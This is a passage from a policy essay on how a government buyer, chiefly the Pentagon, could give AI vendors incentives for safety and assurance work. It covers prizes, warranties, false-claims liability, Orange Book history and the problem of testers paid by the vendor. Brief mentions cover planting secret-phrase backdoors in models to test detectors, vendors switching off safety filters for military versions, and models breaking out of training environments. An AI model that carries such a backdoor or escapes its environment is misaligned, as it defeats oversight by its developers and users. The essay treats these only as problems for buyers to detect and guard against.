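The same formula suggests that reimbursement would have little effect on an AI vendor with mostly civilian customers. If the Pentagon provided 2 per cent of its sales, the subsidy would fall to about one cent per dollar. A vendor that sells only commercial products at fixed prices would get nothing, because it has no cost-based contract to charge the overhead to. Belenzon and Cioaca note that even a contractor that can recover its research costs this way bears the risk that future contracts won't come.

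A government could subsidize safety research more generously than other research, but it would then have to inspect each project and decide what counts. Because much safety work also improves the product, a vendor could relabel the existing work of several hundred engineers as safety research and collect the subsidy without changing what they do.

### Payment for results

A buyer that can test the finished system can tie payment to the result instead of assessing the vendor's assurance work. Suppose it withholds $10 million until the system passes an acceptance test. The vendor has a 60 per cent chance of passing without further work, and $3 million of assurance work would raise that to 95 per cent. This would increase the expected payment by $3.5 million, so the vendor would find the work just worthwhile.

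A poorly designed test can easily destroy this incentive. If the vendor gets three attempts and passing is largely a matter of luck, it has a 94 per cent chance of passing at least once without doing any extra work. The buyer could remove most of this advantage by averaging the results of all attempts. The buyer also needs questions that the vendor has had no chance to practise on.

Paying a vendor when its system passes a test suits faults that occur often enough to be counted in the test, such as misread regulations or missed vehicles, but it is a poor way to reward a search for rare faults. A model that behaves dangerously once in a million requests will almost certainly pass a test of 10,000 requests, and the vendor will collect the full payment whether or not it looked for the fault.

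Prizes reward research that is useful beyond one contract. In the earlier example, no vendor would spend $8 million alone on a detection method worth $5 million to each of the four. If success were certain, a prize of slightly more than $3 million would persuade one of them to fund it. If the research had only an even chance of working, the prize would have to exceed $11 million, since the vendor would collect the prize and the $5 million benefit only half the time. The government should also require the winner to publish the method, or the other three vendors may never get it.

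To award the prize, the buyer must be able to recognise success. It could train several models to misbehave when given a secret phrase, mix them with normal ones, and see whether a contestant can pick them out. But the contestant may then build a detector for the kind of flaw the buyer's engineers tend to plant. That detector would be much less useful against flaws planted by a real enemy.

The Hamilton Project, an American economic policy programme, proposed that the federal government use prizes more widely, arguing that they could attract private investment worth more than the award. It also recommended advance commitments, in which a government promises to buy a set quantity of a product if someone makes one that meets stated performance goals. An advantage of both is that the government pays nothing for failure. But *Innovation inducement prizes* warns that the evidence on whether prizes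 work is very limited, because researchers rarely know what inventors would have done without them.

### Warranties

A warranty makes the vendor pay when its system fails, without a soldier or an official having to prove negligence in court. In the earlier model, it raises α, the share of the loss that the vendor bears. If a serious failure would cost the vendor $20 million under the warranty, then spending $3 million on assurance work that reduces the chance of one from 25 to 5 per cent would lower its expected warranty costs by $4 million. The vendor does the work because it saves more than it costs.

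For a warranty to work, the buyer must be able to observe a failure and trace it to the model. This is difficult when an outdated map or a badly worded request could have produced the same mistake, and the vendor has an incentive to blame those other causes. The vendor's lawyers can also word the warranty so that it is nearly worthless. For example, a promise that the service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time costs the vendor nothing if the service is always available but often wrong.

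A warranty also protects the buyer only up to the amount the vendor can pay. A start-up with $10 million in the bank can't pay a $400 million claim, and it may accept the risk of one because bankruptcy limits its losses. The buyer could require insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake examines the system first. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that careful pricing by insurers would give vendors less reason to understate their risks. That depends on insurers learning to judge those risks themselves.

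### False certificates

Buyers often ask a vendor to certify that it has done something the buyers can't easily check. The False Claims Act gives such a certificate much of its force. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A contractor that violates the Act normally owes three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty for each false claim. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and, if the suit succeeds, usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered.

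Suppose a vendor saves $3 million by skipping tests that it certifies it has done, and the government loses $5 million as a result. Triple damages would be $15 million, so even before penalties and legal costs, the vendor can expect to gain from lying only if the chance of having to pay is below 20 per cent. An engineer who knows that the tests never took place could receive between $2.25 million and $4.5 million for bringing the case, so the vendor can't safely assume that the government won't find out. A lawyer at Steptoe told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026), in a discussion of another set of contractor rules, that a disgruntled employee or a competitor could bring allegations under the Act.

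The definition of "knowingly" also helps with vendors that avoid looking for dangers so they have nothing to report. If a vendor must certify that it has looked, and an executive signs without checking, the company may be liable for reckless disregard.

But the Act punishes dishonesty, so a vendor that honestly reports worthless tests does not violate it. For example, a vendor can truthfully certify that it follows "industry best practice", a phrase too vague to prove false. A more useful certificate would state that the version now in use correctly answered 94 per cent of 2,000 test questions absent from its training data. Officials also have to act on false certificates, because if they knowingly keep paying, the vendor can argue that the falsehood made no difference to them.

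### Penalising shareholders

President Trump issued Executive Order 14372 in January 2026. According to Steptoe's *Defense Contractors Face Increased Enforcement Risk and New Restrictions of Buybacks*, it told the defence secretary to identify suppliers of critical weapons and equipment that were performing badly or investing too little in their government contracts while buying back shares or paying money out to shareholders. The order also requires future contracts to prohibit share buybacks and dividends in certain circumstances, as Law360's *Open Questions After Defense Contractor Executive Order* explains.

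In principle this could make a company's owners care about assurance. However, the Steptoe lawyer told Defense One that he did not see how the Pentagon could write a contract clause that clearly defined what counts as investing too little. Without a defined standard, a vendor will probably spend on whatever officials are most likely to notice. The threat would also have little effect on a young AI company that has never paid a dividend, though it could matter to Microsoft or Google if the Pentagon applied the order to them.

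### Later orders as the prize

For much of the defence industry, the main reward for good research has been the orders that follow it. A company develops an aircraft under one contract and then builds it for years under others. Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, argued that the profit on those later contracts works as a prize for innovation, and that defence procurement has to be organised this way. If production earned only a normal return, a company would gain little from winning the production contracts. Rogerson used stock-market data to estimate the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found them to be large.

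*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) explains where the profit comes from. The government negotiates a fixed price for each batch of aircraft before it knows what the previous batch cost, so a contractor that finds a cheaper way to build them keeps the savings until the negotiated price reflects the lower cost. The researchers work for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works mainly for the Pentagon.

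Such profits look like waste to an official who doesn't know their purpose. Rogerson (1992) complained in *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* that the Pentagon's profit rules did not openly state this purpose. An AI buyer could make the same mistake and drive the price of every later order down to cost, leaving vendors no reason to invest in the first one.

Belenzon and Cioaca tested the idea on a much larger scale than Lichtenberg had, matching $5.9 trillion of federal contracts between 1980 and 2015 to 4,520 American public companies. To isolate the effect of the contracts, they predicted each company's research contracts from government spending elsewhere in its industry and, separately, from the gap between the budgets agencies requested and those Congress gave them. They also studied the end of the Cold War, which moved contracts between industries for geopolitical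 reasons.

An extra $10 million in government research contracts led a company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on research, or 47 cents per contract dollar. The company also published 3 per cent more scientific papers and employed 10 per cent more renowned scientists, but did not obtain more patents. *Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (Knott, 2025) reports that an older study of national totals, by Levy and Terleckyj, found a smaller effect of 27 cents per contract dollar.

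AI companies have little reason to produce findings that help their rivals, so it matters what kind of research contracts encourage. Belenzon and Cioaca found that government contracts led companies to produce more papers that rivals' patents cited, and more papers that the companies' own patents did not cite. Contracts therefore seem able to increase some of the research that markets undersupply.

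They attribute the effect to contractors' hope of winning large orders without competition. Contractors received an average of $93 million a year in ordinary purchases, against $18 million in research contracts. Of the companies that won a research contract, 84 per cent later received at least one purchase contract without competition, compared with 35 per cent of the others. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of a research contract, because the companies that won one were also much larger.

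Lichtenberg found that competition stimulates research and that other contracts do little to encourage it. This is consistent with the finding above if companies invest to win a competition whose winner then gets years of orders without another one. Competing again for every small order would make each win less valuable, and giving the whole series to a favoured company at the outset would leave nobody with a reason to compete.

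The effect has weakened over the decades. Belenzon and Cioaca suggest that the government has separated research from later purchases by holding more competitions and buying more commercial products. Most AI purchases fit that pattern. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements are a partial exception, because US law lets the Pentagon award a production contract after a successful prototype without another competition if it originally chose the vendor competitively. The Pentagon could take advantage of this by deciding, before work starts, which assurance tests a prototype must pass to count as successful.

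### A second vendor

A reward stops motivating a vendor once the vendor is certain to receive it. Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2011) argue in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* that the government must be able to cancel later orders, reduce them or give them to another vendor. In their case studies, the makers of the C-17 transport aircraft came under pressure because the Pentagon could have bought an existing aircraft instead, and a privately developed radio put similar pressure on a military radio programme. The government had less influence over satellite makers because it often bought only a few satellites and put development and construction into a single contract.

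An AI buyer can keep a second vendor ready by connecting that vendor's model to the same data and giving it the same tests. The first vendor then risks losing orders if its results are worse. The buyer must be able to see the difference in quality, or it will move the work to whichever vendor has the more pleasant interface. It must also be able to switch, and a vendor can legitimately discourage switching by adding features that users like and that work only with its own system.

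Keeping two vendors also divides the profit between them. In the tender example, raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points was worth $5 million because the winner expected $50 million in profit. If the buyer promised to split the work equally between two winners, each would expect $25 million, so the same increase would be worth only $2.5 million, less than the $3 million cost of the assurance work. An 80–20 split, which the buyer could reverse if the leader's test results deteriorated, would keep more of the incentive.

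Vendors also have to believe the threat. *A market reaction to DOD contract delay* (2007) found that contractors' shareholders gained, on average, on news of a delay to a Pentagon project. Investors apparently did not expect any government penalty to exceed what the contractor gained from the delay. Rogerson's *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994) considered incentive problems inside government as well as between government and companies. A problem inside government could arise here, because the official who would have to move the work may be the one who chose the first vendor.

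### Do requirements keep good vendors away?

Critics usually object that requirements drive vendors away and protect established contractors. Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. Spending $3 million to qualify for a contract takes 6 per cent of a $50 million profit but 60 per cent of a $5 million one. Established contractors can also influence the requirements. Lichtenberg describes how defence companies tried to shape what the government wanted long before it published a request for proposals. A company that first heard of a project from the published request had almost no chance of winning the contract.

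Bowne surveyed business leaders at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. He concluded that the firms find the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract rules, and that they prefer flexible, negotiated agreements to fixed requirements. However, almost any supplier would say it preferred lighter terms, and the firms' continued interest in the Pentagon suggests that the existing burden has not put most of them off.

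Better evidence comes from the US Air Force, which in 2018 changed how it bought research from small companies. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a way to measure the health of "High Impedance Resistive Materials". In its new open competitions, a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly lost. The two groups should otherwise have been very similar, so later differences between them were probably due to the award.

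Winning an open award raised a company's chance of a further military contract by 11 percentage points, or 69 per cent, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same researchers. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of getting a patent by 9. A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it did make a company more likely to win another award from the same small-business programme, the kind of dependence on insiders that critics of requirements fear.

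The open competitions attracted younger companies with less defence experience, so they might have succeeded only because better companies entered. Howell and colleagues checked this by looking at 507 companies that had applied to both kinds of competition, and still found a large difference. Their measure of military adoption was a contract worth more than $50,000 within two years, which is evidence that someone in the armed forces wanted the technology, but not that it worked safely.

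These results are a good argument against telling vendors how to do their research. A buyer that lists the safety studies it wants will get those studies, but a vendor may know of a problem that no official has thought of. Some of the money for safety work should therefore go to open competitions in which vendors propose both the problem and the solution. But the Air Force study did not compare companies that had to pass safety tests with companies that didn't, so it is not a reason to drop a minimum standard for the finished system.

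The government can also keep the cost of a requirement from falling on small vendors by running the tests itself and asking for little paperwork. A company of thirty people with a good model could then qualify without a compliance department. Some vendors will still fail and drop out, as the test intends when their models are unsafe for the job. Losing a vendor is more serious when only two can do the work, because the remaining one no longer has to worry about being replaced. The government may then do better to pay to fix the weaker vendor's model than to exclude that vendor.

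## Is the government a large enough customer to change what AI vendors do?

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI has a ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year if spread over two years. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, it would provide about 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue a year, equal to about 18 hours of revenue. The amount the Pentagon had committed by March 2026 equals about 20 minutes of revenue.

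Annualised revenue is an informal measure that usually extends one recent period to a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Even if the true figure were only $35 billion, the Pentagon's share would be below 0.3 per cent.

Other agreements, whose prices are not public, may add to the Pentagon's share of OpenAI's revenue. If the Pentagon paid $20 a month for each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users and all the money went to OpenAI, that would be $408 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of revenue. The government would have to spend $5 billion a year with OpenAI to provide a tenth of its revenue.

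A customer's importance can also shrink quickly as the vendor grows. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion a few months later, according to Particle News. A contract worth $100 million a year would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

Companies that depend on defence sales have much more to lose. In the mid-1980s, the Pentagon accounted for nearly 70 per cent of sales at the major contractors that Lichtenberg studied. If it had moved a tenth of its orders from one of them to another supplier, that company would have lost about 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI would lose 0.02 per cent from a similar cut. Some companies that build military products on other people's models may depend on the Pentagon just as heavily. The government can put strong pressure on these companies, but they can't retrain the underlying model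 or inspect its training data.

The vendor also considers the cost of a change. If a $100 million contract brings $30 million in profit, the vendor can easily afford $5 million of extra tests on the military version of its model, but it won't spend $300 million changing how it trains every model it sells. A small customer can therefore get additions to a product much more easily than it can get a different product.

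### The Orange Book

The Pentagon had the same difficulty with computers in the 1980s. It wanted machines that could hold secret files while people without clearance to see those files used the same machines for other work. It had first paid research contractors to develop such machines, but in the late 1970s it decided to publish criteria that commercial vendors could meet in their ordinary products, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Officials hoped that other customers would buy these products too. Turn's *Trusted Computer Systems* (1981), a RAND study for the Pentagon, examined the need for them in civilian agencies, state and local governments and private companies.

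The criteria came out in August 1983 in a document known as the Orange Book. It sorted systems into seven classes, from D (minimal protection) to A1. In the C classes, users decided who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the computer labelled each file with a classification and stopped anyone without the right clearance from reading it, even if the file's owner wanted to share it.

By late October 1990 the government had given 20 ratings in class C1 or above, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, and most of them were near the bottom of the scale:

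| Class | What the vendor had to provide | Ratings by October 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also, a record of users' actions, and no old data left in new files | 13 |
| B1 | Also, classification labels that the system enforces | 3 |
| B2 | Also, a formal model of the security rules | 2 |
| B3 | Also, a convincing argument that the design fits the model | 0 |
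| A1 | Also, a demonstration of that fit using approved proof software | 1 |

Even A1 required proof only of the design. Proving the program itself correct, line by line, was impractical for systems of that size.

The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), ran the evaluations. Teams from the government and federally funded research centres examined each product and assigned it to a class. Vendors could argue with the teams but could not overrule them.

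Vendors soon found the results hard to predict. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's access-control program RACF as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 it was rated only C1. People at the time attributed the lower rating to old data that could remain in new files. IBM's engineers thought fixing the problem would slow the computer too much, though a competing product had fixed it and received a C2. Other disputes were about wording, such as which parts of a system counted as "objects" that needed protection. In 1988, an entry on an online forum that the evaluators shared with vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

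Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation at those levels, because they couldn't judge a system they didn't understand. But Lipner says vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, and that the engineers building the products did not use them.

### Ratings that came too late

A vendor took about three to six years to develop and release a product, and the evaluation tended to come late in that period. The rating often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. The center was completing about five evaluations a year, and one of its staff said, "We don't speed things up." The National Academies blamed the delays on a shortage of evaluators, many of whom had little experience with complex systems.

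The database company Sybase began work in 1985 on a secure product designed to meet class B1, and released it in February 1990. The government had not yet finished the criteria for databases, so nobody could rate the product. The Air Force adopted it anyway for a system that monitored military airlifts, and expected to use it for a full year before seeing any official evaluation.

The Air Force's decision was sensible if it needed the database, but it also showed vendors that they could sell to the military without a rating. The National Academies found that agencies which nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available, useful and compatible with what they already had. In a sample of 30 government requests for proposals from 1989, only 13 cited the official security standards, and five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement from one purchase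 of personal computers because no suitable machines existed, and vendors had little reason to build them while agencies would buy others.

An AI evaluation would have to be much faster, since vendors now replace models within months.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, a large American computer maker, went further than most vendors. In 1981 it conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers, a core program that would control all access to information. A prototype was running by 1984, and full trials with outside users began in late 1989. The trials went well and the developers were confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990 without selling a copy.

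By then the VAX model the kernel ran on was slow and expensive beside Digital's newer machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for large shared computers, while much of the market had moved to individual workstations. American export controls would probably have blocked many sales abroad, even to close NATO allies. Digital had plans to fix the technical problems but didn't expect to earn the money back.

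Lipner, the Digital manager responsible for the decision, who later wrote the Orange Book's history, attributes the cancellation to too few buyers. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, and some colleagues thought there were enough potential buyers. But other companies reached similar conclusions. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the first A1 system, a secure communications processor called SCOMP, and never broke even. When it redesigned the system, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating instead of B3 would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

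Digital invested, betting that the government would buy what it said it wanted. The published criteria specified what Digital would have to build, but didn't commit the government to buying it. If the Pentagon had contracted in 1984 to buy a fixed number of A1 systems, Digital could have compared a known income with the cost of finishing the work.

### When government demand did work

The government had more success at the bottom of the scale. In 1987, under the slogan "C2 by '92", it ordered agencies that handled sensitive information on shared computers to have C2 protection by 1992. Lipner's figures show 35 completed evaluations, across all classes, in the ten years to 1993 and another 28 in 1994 and 1995. Some were of new versions of products that already had a rating, so the number of secure products grew by less. But it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system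 that had not passed a C2 evaluation.

Government customers were still a minority of the market, but they persuaded vendors to meet the C2 criteria because C2 was close to what vendors already sold and a vendor could put the same features into every copy. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway. As outside researchers looked for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, it became clear that products officially evaluated against the government's criteria withstood attack no better than the rest.

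The NSA did better with the STU-III, a telephone that encrypted calls. According to the National Academies, five companies competed to design it and three went on to make it. The first products appeared less than three years after the contracts, although years of research came before them. The price of secure communications fell from more than $10,000 a unit to about $2,000. In 1990 the Pentagon bought several thousand of the phones, most to lend to defence contractors. This also solved a problem for potential buyers, because a secure phone is useless unless the person at the other end has one.

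The STU-III had reliable orders and the VAX kernel did not, but a telephone is also much simpler than an operating system. Larger orders might not have saved the higher Orange Book classes. The Naval Research Laboratory tested a message system based on the same kind of security rules and found it almost unusable. Private companies did not want the rules, since few sort their staff and files into levels of secrecy. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Orange Book contributor Schaefer, adds that the classes were meant for standalone computers, which were becoming less common.

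Private companies won't keep investing to meet a standard unless the government reliably buys products that meet it, but a government can also commit itself to buying the wrong thing. A government buying AI could reduce both risks by testing a requirement with ordinary users, then promising a minimum order to vendors that meet it. It would probably get the most for its money on features that commercial customers also want, such as accurate reading of documents, because vendors can recover the cost from many buyers. Far fewer customers will pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service that has tampered with the training data, so the government should expect to bear most of that cost itself.

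### Influence that does not come from revenue

The government can offer a vendor things that a larger commercial customer can't, such as access to classified data and missions. The vendor can use this access to learn how its model handles incomplete intelligence reports or deliberate deception. The access is worth less if secrecy rules prevent the vendor from using what it learns in its other products. The government could still grant access in stages. A model might start with 50 analysts on one network and reach 5,000 only after passing tests on the analysts' tasks.

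The government's approval or hostility may also influence whether other customers buy from a vendor. Anthropic told investors that the government's actions and attitude towards the company could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). If official hostility drove away 2 per cent of $47 billion in annual revenue, the loss would be $940 million a year, more than nine times a $100 million contract.

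A prospectus is weak evidence that this will happen, because companies use it to list almost anything that could go wrong. Anthropic's also mentions human extinction (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company's sales more than tripled in the months when the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. By early December its shares were trading 45 per cent above their IPO price, according to Forlini. It might have grown even faster with the Pentagon's approval, but the dispute clearly did not drive away most customers.

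OpenAI may now care more about a prestigious customer. Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20 per cent below its own expectations, and that it plans to go public in 2027. This financial pressure could also make it less willing to delay a profitable release for extra tests.

Governments can also combine their purchases. If 20 agencies and allied governments each spent $100 million a year with OpenAI, they would provide 4 per cent of its revenue. They would have to accept one another's tests, though they could buy different products. Governments did not accept one another's tests in the Orange Book years. The American programme accepted only American vendors, other countries set up their own programmes, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. Governments replaced the competing schemes with an international one,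 the Common Criteria, only at the end of the 1990s.

Exclusion is a harsher kind of pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". That makes its threat to leave more credible. But the law limits how far the exclusion can reach. Anthropic argued that the supply chain designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that contractors could still use it for other work. The company had an incentive to read the law narrowly, but if it was right, the designation put little of its commercial revenue at risk.

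A government has much more power over vendors as a regulator than as a customer. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that same month to argue against an export control. Such a control can cut a vendor off from foreign customers worth far more than any Pentagon contract. Officials could threaten one to win better terms for the Pentagon, but vendors would then have reason to fear that safety regulation was a bargaining tactic.

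The government has a different sort of influence over features that only governments need. No commercial customer will pay for a model that runs on a network cut off from the internet and handles secret files, so the government must cover the cost. In return, it can set the specification, as the NSA did for its telephone. Its influence would be greatest before the vendor builds the feature, while the vendor still needs the government's money to start.

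### Using influence to remove safeguards

The same influence can make a system less safe, and a small customer may find this easier than making it safer. In an afternoon, a vendor can switch off a filter that blocks certain requests, but developing a reliable way to detect hidden behaviour in a model might take years and many millions of dollars. A contract that brings $30 million in profit would not pay for a $200 million research programme, but it is a strong incentive to remove a filter.

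The vendor also has to consider how its staff and other customers would react if it gave up a safeguard. Anthropic gave up Pentagon work over limits on Claude's use, so giving up some safeguards evidently has drawbacks for a vendor beyond the engineering time. Secrecy reduces those drawbacks on a classified network, where few outsiders would learn of the change.

Some safeguards interfere with legitimate military work. The buyer can test whether a filter does by asking the model several hundred of its users' real questions with the filter on and off, then counting the useful answers and dangerous errors in each case.

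Government demands for better security usually help a vendor's other customers too. If the Pentagon required a vendor to halve the number of employees who could copy a model's weights, everyone who used that model would be better protected. But a vendor can remove a safeguard from the military version alone, so its commercial customers would have no reason to object and might never find out.

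## What goes wrong when the vendor tests itself or pays the tester?

A government that wants to know whether a vendor has kept a safeguard or fixed a fault usually has to ask the vendor. Vendors also do most of the testing that the public hears about. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a survey of 75 system cards, found that 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations it counted were internal. Some of the outside evaluators had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

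A vendor's own tests are still useful. Its engineers know where a model is likely to be weak and can examine the model's internals. Vendors also sometimes report against their own interest, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that it had accidentally graded its models' written reasoning. But a buyer who reads only the vendor's report can't tell which tests the vendor left out.

### What vendors write about themselves

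American cities and counties have tried to standardise vendors' self-reporting. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete an "AI FactSheet", a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics like training data, performance and intended use. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information) and settled disagreements by discussion.

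Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score on that subject, and 22 got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which means little unless the buyer knows what the questions were. No vendor reported results on a publicly available set of test questions, so buyers couldn't compare products.

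The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, which vendors treated as a place to advertise, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also feared that competitors would obtain technical details through public-records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it.

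The researchers scored how informative the answers were, not whether they were true. They also interviewed only small vendors, with at most 200 staff, so the study is a poor guide to what OpenAI would tell the Pentagon in confidence. A vendor speaking in confidence wouldn't have to fear competitors, but it would still want to make the sale.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the form to start a conversation, not to certify a product. A privacy specialist in one city recalled a vendor that gave frank, imperfect answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. A buyer that marks vendors down for admitting weaknesses will hear about fewer of them. It could instead use the vendor's answers to decide what to test, and base the purchase on the test results.

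The same approach would suit the risk forecasts that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts require from vendors. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who criticized those forecasts, also told The Intercept that AI companies should not take over decisions about life-or-death risks. She is right to separate measuring a risk from accepting it. A vendor may know that its model misidentifies one vehicle in 200, but it has no authority to decide that this error rate is acceptable for choosing targets.

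Khlaaf's wider objection, set out in the AI Now Institute report *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is that tests favoured by AI companies are displacing older military methods, which assess whether a system is fit for a particular purpose. For instance, a vendor might show that its model can write software and refuses to help build a biological weapon, but an officer who wants to use the model to find vehicles would still not know how often it mistakes a bus for a lorry.

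This is a good argument against accepting the vendor's tests as a substitute for the military's own, but a weaker one against running the vendor's tests at all, because the older methods assume a system with a defined purpose and a fairly stable design. A tester who follows the older methods may never check whether a model breaks out of its training environment. Vendors have seen that happen, so an outside tester can use their forecasts to decide what to look for.

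### The price of an honest report

Hiring an outside firm doesn't solve the problem if the firm depends on the vendor for its next job. Suppose a vendor pays a laboratory to test a model, and the laboratory finds that the model should fail. If reporting the failure means losing a 50 per cent chance of future work that would bring in $1 million in profit, an honest report costs the laboratory $0.5 million on average.

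The laboratory also has to weigh the risk that someone discovers a false pass. Suppose the penalty is $2 million and failing the model would cost the laboratory $0.5 million. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is only $0.1 million, so the laboratory gains by lying. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected penalty is $0.6 million and honesty is cheaper. The two costs are equal at 25 per cent.

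| Who picks the next tester | Chance of discovering a false pass | Expected cost of honesty ($m) | Expected cost of a false pass ($m) | Cheaper choice for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | False pass |
| The vendor | 30% | 0.5 | 0.6 | Honest report |
| A lottery | 5% | 0 | 0.1 | Honest report |

If the government assigns laboratories at random, a laboratory does not lose future work by displeasing the vendor, so even a small chance of a penalty is enough to deter false reports. The government could instead let vendors continue to choose their laboratories and raise the penalty. But with a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million, which could bankrupt a small laboratory.

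Most pressure on testers is probably subtler than this. A laboratory that wants to be hired again may try 50 attacks instead of 500, or describe a serious fault as "an area for improvement". It hasn't lied, so a penalty for false reports doesn't apply. An unpaid or randomly assigned tester can also do careless work, but it has less reason to favour the vendor.

A vendor can get a misleading result even when every tester is honest. Suppose each of five laboratories independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain fault. If a vendor hires all five and shows the buyer only the most favourable report, there is a 41 per cent chance that this report misses the fault. To prevent this, the buyer could require vendors to register each test before it starts and to disclose every result.

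### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when these incentives change comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

The court had foreseen conflicts of interest, so auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

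Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the others under the old one for comparison. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
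- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

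Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in factory smoke, and that 73 per cent of plants were at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

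Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 per cent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't alone explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, on average by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

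Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI vendor will likewise have little reason to fix a fault if the buyer reads about it and buys the system anyway.

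The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. When they added the accuracy bonus a year later, reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts probably depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher pay and keep filing false reports if nobody back-checked their work. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency could still win them clients if plants chose their own auditors.

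Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the benefits might shrink after the two years they studied, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

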